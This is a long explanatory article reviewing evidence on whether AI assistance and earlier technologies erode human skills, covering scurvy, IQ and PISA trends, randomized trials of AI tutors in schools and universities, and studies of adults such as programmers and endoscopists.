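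Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews were back on fresh food before they could fall ill. Then a British Arctic expedition of 1875 came down with scurvy despite its lime juice. Doctors began to doubt the remedy, and many decided that tainted tinned meat caused the disease. Robert Scott's men had scurvy in Antarctica in 1902, more than a century after the navy had nearly eliminated it.

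The written instructions had survived, but nobody understood them well enough to know which change would ruin the cure. Better technology also hid the mistake, much as a flight computer hides that a pilot has lost track of the route. Scientists later recovered the knowledge through experiments. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed grain developed scurvy, which allowed them to test one food after another. Chemists identified vitamin C around 1930.

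In both cases, an institution that had the resources to run experiments recovered the knowledge, which the Torres islanders could not easily do. AI should make such recovery easier, since it can search old records and suggest what to try. But someone has to notice the loss first, and for scurvy that took decades.

### The rise and fall of IQ scores

A society can keep every technique it has while its people become less able on average. IQ tests provide the longest series of results for successive cohorts. For most of the twentieth century, scores rose by about three points a decade in the countries studied, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Test publishers keep resetting the average to 100, so an individual's score doesn't show the rise.

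IQ scores rose too fast for genetic change to be the cause. The likely causes include longer schooling, better health and more practice at abstract problems. Flynn doubted that people had become so much cleverer in general, since the gains were large on abstract puzzles and small on arithmetic and general knowledge. Still, children kept outscoring the generation that raised and taught them. Scores also rose while machines were taking over much of people's physical and clerical work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an easier life generally makes people less able.

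The rise in scores has since stopped or reversed in several countries. The best evidence on why comes from Norway, where the army tests nearly all young men at about age 18 or 19. A 2018 analysis by the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg covered men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose across birth years until about 1975, then fell until the earlier gain had roughly disappeared.

Two possible explanations were that less able parents were having more children and that immigration had changed who took the test. Bratsberg and Rogeberg checked both by comparing brothers. If the decline came only from a change in which families had sons, there should be no decline between older and younger brothers in the same family, after allowing for birth order. But the comparison showed the full rise and fall within families. Something in the surroundings of young Norwegians had changed, such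 as their schools, their health or how they spent their time, but the researchers could not tell which.

The Norwegian decline looks more like an effect of changing conditions on each cohort than a loss that parents pass on and their children add to. The brothers in the study had the same parents, so having less capable parents cannot explain why the younger ones scored lower. Their teachers might have been weaker, but nothing in the study shows that.

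AI assistants could not have caused the fall in scores, because the last men in the study took the test around 2010, more than ten years before ChatGPT. Part of the fall may reflect less practice at arithmetic rather than weaker reasoning. The army's test includes arithmetic, and young men who had grown up with calculators had practiced it less than their fathers.

### School and adult tests before chatbots

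Tests of school subjects measure skills closer to those teachers and employers care about. PISA, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science under supervision. Between 2018 and 2022, the average for OECD countries fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading, and barely changed in science. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year's learning, so the average pupil in 2022 was about three-quarters of a year behind the average pupil in 2018 in mathematics and half a year behind in reading.

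These were the largest falls PISA had recorded, and almost all the pupils took the test before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The pandemic may have contributed, but the OECD found no clear difference between countries that had closed their schools for long periods and countries that had hardly closed them. Average scores in reading and science had also been falling for about a decade. Japan's scores rose in all three subjects over the same four years, so whatever lowered the average did not affect every country.

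Adults show a similar pattern. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65. Its second round, in 2022 and 2023, covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. Since the first round about a decade earlier, literacy had clearly improved only in Finland and Denmark, and had stayed flat or fallen elsewhere. Numeracy had improved in eight countries. In the United States, the average literacy score fell from 271 in 2017 to 258 in 2023.

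Interviewing for the survey began before ChatGPT existed and ended within its first year, when few adults had used a chatbot for long. The survey tests whoever lives in a country at the time, so the country's average reading score can fall without any one person's reading getting worse. Ageing and immigration explain part of the decline in some countries.

These results make it harder to detect an effect of AI. If reading scores were already falling, they might well have kept falling without chatbots, so a further drop after 2022 would be evidence of harm from AI only if it was steeper than the earlier trend. PISA's 2025 round was the first to test pupils who had been able to use chatbots for several years of school. A country's score in that round reflects any effect of chatbots along with everything else that changed, including phones and the after-effects of the pandemic.

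The ALEKS study came closer than national averages to isolating the effect of AI because it compared graph problems with word problems, and a general decline in students' ability or effort should have lowered results on both equally. National averages combine all kinds of task, and without records of who used AI and for what, researchers can't use them to separate its effect from a decline that was already under way.

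## Trials of AI tutoring in schools and universities

A randomized trial can isolate the effect of a chatbot, which national test scores cannot do. Researchers randomly choose which students get the tool, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and then test everyone without it. Such trials have run in schools and universities in several countries since 2023, with results ranging from a clear loss in learning to a very large gain.

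### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. A chatbot raised their practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their exam scores by 17 percent. Two of the researchers later worked on the chess trial. The journal PNAS published the final version of the paper in 2025.

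The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one they had just practised. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had an answer-giving assistant that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model, GPT-4. Its prompt included the correct solution to each problem, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

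| What students had in practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Answer-giving assistant | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17 percent loss is about five points on a hundred-point exam, with a plausible range of one to ten points. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users scored about the same on the exam as students who had only a textbook.

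Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had leaned on the answer-giving assistant instead of working through the problems. The assistant's errors do not seem to explain the harm, although it made many. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If wrong answers had misled the students, they should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions the assistant got wrong. Its errors clearly lowered practice scores but had little effect on exam scores. Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students who copy from them would get better practice scores but would probably learn no more.

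Students with either tool overestimated how much it had helped them. Those with the answer-giving assistant did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Unlike the assistant, the guided tutor had the correct solutions and was told to withhold them, so we can't be sure how much each difference contributed. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it can't show what students retain. A later one might have found a bigger loss from the assistant, or some benefit from the guided tutor. Even so, the OECD used this trial to illustrate its warning that AI may weaken the retention of knowledge, according to Atagün's *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

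### Tutors for a particular course

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching over two lessons for 194 physics students at Harvard. One group studied the first topic with the tutor and the second in class, and the other group did the reverse. On a test straight after the lesson, students had learned roughly twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. The study was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

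The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers, a method that usually beats lecturing. The AI tutor took students through the same activities, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, according to the public broadcaster KQED. It encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Since so much of the teaching was the same, the most likely reason for the gain is that students could go at their own pace and ask about whatever confused them, which is hard in a full classroom.

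In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers suggest using the tutor to introduce material before class, so that class time can go to harder problems and group work. Students would then move on to harder work, as the defenders of calculators had hoped. But two lessons with Harvard students are little evidence of how the tutor would work over a school year with teenagers who dislike physics.

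Kestin's tutor encouraged students to think first. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether forcing them to do so helps. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group only read. Another could also question an AI tutor at any time, and a third could do so only after reading alone for ten minutes. The tutor drew its answers from the course material. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

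Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than students who only read, so the average student with the tutor would outscore about 59 percent of the reading-only group. The gain was larger for students who had the tutor from the start (0.34) than for those who had to wait for it (0.13, which could be chance). The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting any data.

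Fischer and colleagues call the difference between the two tutor groups significant in their summary, but it falls short of the usual standard. If the wait made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about once in fifteen trials. The records of what students did are more informative. Those with free access read for almost six minutes before their first question and asked more as they went on, while those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think the wait let unresolved questions pile up, and that students would have learned more by clearing up each one as it arose.

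Nobody in the study could take notes or highlight the text, as most students can, so those without a tutor had few ways to work actively on it. Part of the tutor's benefit may have come from giving the others something to do.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by researchers from Google and the online mathematics platform Eedi, reports on a trial that compared AI with human tutors. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform either showed a prewritten hint or opened a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor worked alone. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

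Over 90 percent of pupils tutored by LearnLM or a human corrected their mistake immediately, compared with 65 percent of those who saw a written hint. On the first question of the next unit, which covered a different topic, pupils answered correctly 66.2 percent of the time after help from LearnLM, 60.7 percent after help from a human tutor, and 56.2 percent after a written hint.

The 5.5-point lead over human tutors has a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, so a tie is quite possible. The lead over written hints is much more certain. The human tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most a tiny change, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The trial is good evidence for AI as a tutor's assistant, but it doesn't show how pupils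 would fare with LearnLM alone. LearnLM is Google's own product, and Google staff helped run the trial.

### Students with ordinary ChatGPT

These tutors all had instructions or materials suited to a particular course, but most students use an ordinary chatbot, as students did in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest had web search, Wikipedia and the college library. About two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so.

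On a short test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56 percent of the questions right, and those allowed to use it scored almost 7 percentage points higher. On a new test a week later, the scores were about 50 and 55 percent, respectively. The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations both times, though the later estimate is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about half a standard deviation. Students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat clearer and more relevant essays a week later, when nobody could use it.

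Some of the immediate gain may not reflect learning. Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to about a third of the group's lead.

How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. About half of the users asked it mainly to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. The second group handed in much better essays than students without AI on the day, but their essays a week later were no better. Their advantage in the knowledge test also shrank, while the students who had asked for explanations kept more of theirs. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the topic. Still, there is no sign that the students who had ChatGPT write for them ended up knowing less than students without AI.

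The experiment also removed one of the main temptations of AI, which is to finish early. Students couldn't leave early, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Those with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes can stop working. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and do not claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

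### Two years with a tutor in Tennessee

The longest randomized trial so far, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested Khanmigo during ordinary school lessons in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Khanmigo is a guided AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics already attended short daily catch-up sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

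Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more than pupils in other grades on a standard mathematics test. The gain was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. A gain of 0.08 would put the average pupil in a Khanmigo grade ahead of about 53 percent of the other pupils.

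The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't show directly what the AI added. Oreopoulos and Low compared their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI and found a similar gain for each hour of practice. They conclude that practice alone could explain the whole effect. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organization's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes a larger figure, an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part for the whole second year. This is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stayed in it, but it too includes the effect of practice.

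Pupils made little use of Khanmigo in the second year, according to usage records. Ninety-six percent sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercises where they made a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and another 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One pupil told the tutor, in effect, to just give the answer because there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

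In January 2026, Khan Academy changed the software so that Khanmigo opened by itself, but pupils wrote to it no more often than before. Pupils also made little use of a different AI tutoring programme in a Stanford study described by LA School Report. They used the tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to have two half-hour sessions. The education news site Chalkbeat quotes Khan as saying that the Tennessee results highlighted how much motivation matters.

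Oreopoulos and colleagues also required pupils to use an AI tutor after a mistake, in an experiment with one class in the same district. The AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but the estimated gain on a test a week later was small and too imprecise to rely on.

### What happens after months of use

Few trials have tested students again long after they used AI. Contractor and Reyes found only two others with a delayed test, one after a day and one after a week, and both reported gains. In a 2025 trial, André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT did worse, getting about 58 percent of the questions right, compared with about 69 percent for those who had not. The difference is large enough to matter, but the trial was small and covered one course of study.

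*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study of long-term use, was observational rather than randomized. It followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for 30 months. Pupils reported when they had started using AI, and the researchers compared the change in users' scores with the change among pupils who never used it. The two groups had performed equally well beforehand. Within about six months of starting, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18 percent, the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, and their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Their scores in entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work, fell more slowly, by 18 to 24 percent after two years.

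About four-fifths of established users seemed to be having AI do their homework. These users finished faster than even the quickest pupils who worked without AI and got high homework marks, but they did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI performed about as well in exams. Strömberg and colleagues note that these slower users had not already been stronger pupils, which suggests that using AI need not reduce what pupils learn from an hour of work.

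The pattern fits the Turkish trial, but the size of the loss is hard to believe. The loss is 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average score, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to below about 92 percent of pupils who don't use AI. Yet the homework time saved was only 5 or 6 percent of a pupil's weekly study time. The researchers suggest that an hour of homework teaches more than an average hour of study, and that pupils who have AI do their homework probably have it do other work too.

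A bigger problem is that pupils had to recall in June 2025 when they first used AI, and some gave September or October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Chinese chatbots that most pupils used came later still. Yet the study estimates that these early users' scores had fallen by about a quarter within five months. A few pupils may have found an earlier tool, but it could hardly have done their homework well enough to have that effect. Misremembered dates should have blurred the results, so it is odd that the fall lines up so neatly with dates that are probably wrong. The study gives reason to expect that handing homework to AI does harm, but other researchers need to confirm how much. The fall in the ALEKS records, which didn't depend on anyone's memory, was far smaller.

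### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI tool | Time with it | Compared with | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, nearly 1,000 pupils | Answer-giving assistant | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | −0.19 SD, same session |
| Turkey, same trial | Guided tutor | Same | Same | No difference, same session |
| Harvard, 194 students | Guided tutor | One lesson | Class with expert teachers | About twice the gain, same day |
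| Berlin, 334 students | Tutor that answers questions about a text | 15 or 25 minutes | Reading alone | +0.23 SD, same day |
| Britain, 165 pupils | Guided tutor supervised by a person | Chats over two months | Human tutors | +5.5 points on the next topic, possibly chance |
| Middlebury, 211 students | Ordinary ChatGPT | Up to 35 minutes | Web search and reading | +0.27 SD, same day and a week later |
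| Tennessee, about 2,500 pupils | Guided tutor with practice software | Up to two school years | Usual catch-up lessons | +0.06 SD a year |

Much of the variation comes from what the AI replaced. In Turkey it replaced working through exercises, and the exam tested the skill those exercises were meant to build. At Middlebury it replaced some drafting and searching, while the test covered facts and concepts, which a student can learn from a good explanation. At Harvard it replaced a class in which students shared the teacher. AI tutoring also looks better when it is compared with weak teaching or none. Contractor and Reyes cite trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone in which teachers guided pupils' work with a chatbot and scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so some of the gain there may have come from the extra English lessons.

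Student engagement with the tool depends partly on who starts the conversation. In the British trial, a wrong answer led straight into a chat with a tutor, and a person stepped in when the pupil grew frustrated. In Tennessee, pupils had to ask for help themselves, and most of the time they didn't. The design of a guided tutor makes engagement harder to achieve, because it offers more work to pupils who may want less. The students in the Harvard and Berlin trials had chosen to go to university, and those in Berlin also earned money for each correct answer.

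Most of the tests came too early to show whether the learning lasted. Students in the Turkey, Berlin and Harvard trials took their tests the same day they studied, and rereading also looks like a good way to study when the test is that soon. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that results did not vary significantly with how long students used AI. But this does not show whether the learning lasted, because students can use a tool for a whole semester and still take the test the day they stop.

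It's also unclear which students gain or lose most. In Berlin the benefit seemed to go mainly to students who had done badly in an earlier test. At Middlebury the weakest quarter of students gained almost nothing, and in the Chinese county the strongest pupils lost most. None of the trials was large enough to settle whether AI will narrow or widen the gaps within a cohort.

### Do guided tutors help and answer-givers harm?

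The Berlin trial compared early with late access to an AI tutor, so it doesn't test the simple rule many people drew from the Turkish trial, that guided tutors help learning and answer-giving assistants harm it. Students with "unrestricted" access did best in Berlin, but "unrestricted" meant only that they could use the tutor from the first minute. Both groups had the same tutor, which answered questions about a text, and neither group had exercises or an essay for it to complete.

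It does count against a different rule, that students should always struggle alone before they get help. Kapur's pupils also worked alone first and benefited, but they spent the time inventing solutions to a problem. The Berlin students spent it reading, and readers gain little from staying stuck on a definition. The chess players who could get the best move on request did worse because they asked for it in positions they could have solved. Time alone with a task seems to help when students have something to attempt and know enough to attempt it.

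The Middlebury trial is harder to reconcile with the rule that guided tutors help learning and unrestricted chatbots harm it. Students who could use ordinary ChatGPT, which will write an essay for anyone who asks, learned more than those who couldn't. The evidence that guided tutors help is also weak. The guided tutor in Turkey did not change exam scores, and Khanmigo added little or nothing to ordinary practice.

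Contractor and Reyes also gathered 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments, including the Turkish and Berlin trials. AI raised scores on tests taken without it by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses were more common where AI could do the practice for the student, and gains where it acted as a coach. Instructions to withhold answers can stop AI from doing the practice, as can a supervised lesson, a task with no answer to copy, or a student who wants to learn.

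So only a narrower version of the rule holds, which is that students learn less when the tool does the part of the work they needed to practise. An answer-giving assistant makes that easy, and a guided tutor prevents it only while students have no other source of answers. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff stayed in the room during every session with AI to stop students from opening other programs, but students doing homework don't have that supervision.

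## Trials and field studies of AI assistance with adults

Adults who use AI at work or at home rarely have a teacher to stop them asking for the answer. In recent trials, researchers let adults ask for as much help as they liked and then tested them without it. Other researchers have examined the records of doctors and call-centre workers who used AI for months. Most of the trials found lower unassisted performance soon after the help ended, while results from the workplace records are more mixed.

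### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In Experiment 1, people worked through 15 fraction problems, ranging from easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

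Liu and colleagues also wanted to measure persistence, meaning people's willingness to keep working at a problem. Each problem had a skip button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so people who didn't know an answer could guess without losing anything. They therefore treated skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control group) | Effect on solving | Skipped without AI (AI group / control group) |
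|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions, no pretest | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading, with a pretest | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

Much of the result of Experiment 1 may come from how the researchers chose whom to count. They wanted to compare people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the chatbot could get three right by copying its answers, so the researchers dropped only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, compared with 43 of the 163 in the control group. The loss of participants from a study is called attrition, and when one group loses more than another, the groups may no longer be alike.

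A rough calculation suggests that attrition could explain most of the gap. Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak or uninterested people in both groups. If so, about 44 people who stayed in the AI group would have been dropped from the control group. Nobody knows how those 44 people scored, but if they solved one test problem in ten and the chatbot did no harm, so that the rest of the AI group solved 74 percent like the controls, the AI group's average would be about 59 percent. Liu and colleagues observed 57 percent.

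Liu and colleagues saw the problem and ran Experiment 2 with 667 new people. This time everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none or failed an attention check. They lost 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the controls. The controls also had a side panel of worked solutions they had already seen. The researchers removed it before the test, so both groups had to get used to a changed screen.

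With these corrections, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The effect was −0.20 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.36 to −0.03. An effect of −0.20 would put the average person in the AI group below about 58 percent of the controls. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Experiment 2 is the better evidence, and it supports a small loss of unassisted performance but doesn't show whether persistence also fell.

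Even this result may reflect the AI group's lack of practice rather than the loss of a skill they already had. The control group had spent the session practising fractions by hand, and one of the three test problems was identical to one they had already worked on. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group that spent the same time on something unrelated.

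People in the AI group of Experiment 2 also reported how they had used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked it for answers did worst.

| How people used the chatbot | Number | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the harm and asking for hints is safe. Someone who wants to finish quickly may both ask for answers and skip problems later. All four groups had scored about equally on the pretest, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since three easy problems are a poor measure of patience. The people who never used the chatbot had practised alone, just as the controls had, yet they solved 12 percentage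 points more of the test problems than the controls did. Chatbot use can't explain that difference, so the kind of person in each group probably mattered.

In Experiment 3, people read pairs of short texts that disagreed and worked out how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot, and then everyone was given three more without it. On those three, the AI group solved fewer and skipped more, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that AI lowers persistence, but it rests on only about 20 skipped questions among the 85 people in the AI group and two or three among the 83 controls.

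Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner, neither of which the experiments tested. After a chatbot has solved several problems in seconds, one that takes two minutes may feel unreasonably slow. People who have solved nothing alone also have less idea of what they can solve. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, and they had little reason to carry on because their pay did not depend on their answers. Everyone took the test immediately, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

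### Puzzles and essays

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. The 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The AI was simulated, and each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point. To vary how much help people took, the researchers deducted 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

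All the groups improved. Between the first and last phases, people without help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This order would be expected if easy help hinders learning. But if help made no difference, a gap as large as the one between no help and cheap help would still appear by chance about one time in five. The groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group.

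Wu and colleagues put more weight on how people used the help. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. But people again chose how long to think, so this finding may not be a reliable guide for designing tutors. Someone who enjoys puzzles may both think longer and learn faster.

The study of this kind that attracted the most press attention used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest coordination between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of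 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers swapped the conditions for a fourth session. People who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and their brain activity was weaker than that of people used to writing that way. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

The failure to quote is unsurprising, because people remember what they produce better than what they are given. The claim about debt has much weaker support. Only 18 of the 54 people came back for the fourth session. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone also objected that the ChatGPT group was then writing without help for the first time, while the group without tools had already done so three times, so some of the difference may reflect familiarity with the task. EEG measures brain activity during writing, not what the writer learned. Lower activity need not mean damage, because a person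 who lets a machine draft the text has less to do.

### Programmers learning a new library

None of these people needed fractions or logic puzzles for their jobs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, which is closer to ordinary work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme run by the company.

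The 52 participants all programmed regularly, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and then code to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant, built on the older model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, all participants took a quiz on Trio without AI.

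The programmers with AI averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it about 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin also report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is large. At 0.74 standard deviations, it would put the average programmer without AI ahead of about 77 percent of those with it. The effect was more than twice as large in a pilot with 20 people. Small studies often overestimate effects, so even 0.74 may be too high.

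The AI group was not clearly faster, and some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this finding is tentative, but screen recordings suggest a reason. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to correct the misunderstanding before the program would run.

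Participants learned nothing about Trio from other errors. In the pilot, many people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python details, such as how to format a line of text, and only 60 percent finished. For the main study, the researchers gave everyone hints on those details but left the difficulties with Trio in place. A manager could set up an AI assistant to help in the same selective way, but someone would have to know in advance which difficulties were worth keeping.

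Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
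| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The four people who worked longest scored lowest, so time spent on a task is a poor guide to learning. They kept running into problems but passed each one to the assistant. The two who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it scored highest, much as a beginner can learn by studying a worked example.

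Two people are too few to support a recommendation, and curious programmers may both ask for more explanations and remember more. Shen and Tamkin could test this by randomly assigning some people to ask only about concepts and others to request code. For now, the randomized comparison shows that a group with free access to AI learned less on average, and the six patterns are a plausible explanation.

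The pilots also exposed a problem for any study run online. On the first recruitment platform that Shen and Tamkin tried, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stern warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers moved to another platform and checked for AI use with screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. If some people in their control group used a chatbot throughout anyway, their higher test scores would make the chatbot the study provided look more harmful than it was.

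### Endoscopists after AI arrived

Programmers learning Trio were at risk of never-skilling. To study deskilling, researchers need people who already had a skill before they started using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera inspections of the bowel, at four Polish clinics. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

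The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and can be removed during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial of the software, so they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

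Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them.

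The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The new patients may also have had fewer growths to find, for reasons other than age and sex.

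The results from the days with AI give some support to this objection. In randomized trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If nothing else had changed at the clinics, detection with AI should have been at least 28.4 percent, and probably higher. It was 25.3 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would lower detection on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in the earlier trials had also become worse without AI, which made the software look better than it was.

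The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women in the study and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The two clinics that had started with the highest rates fell furthest, and unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

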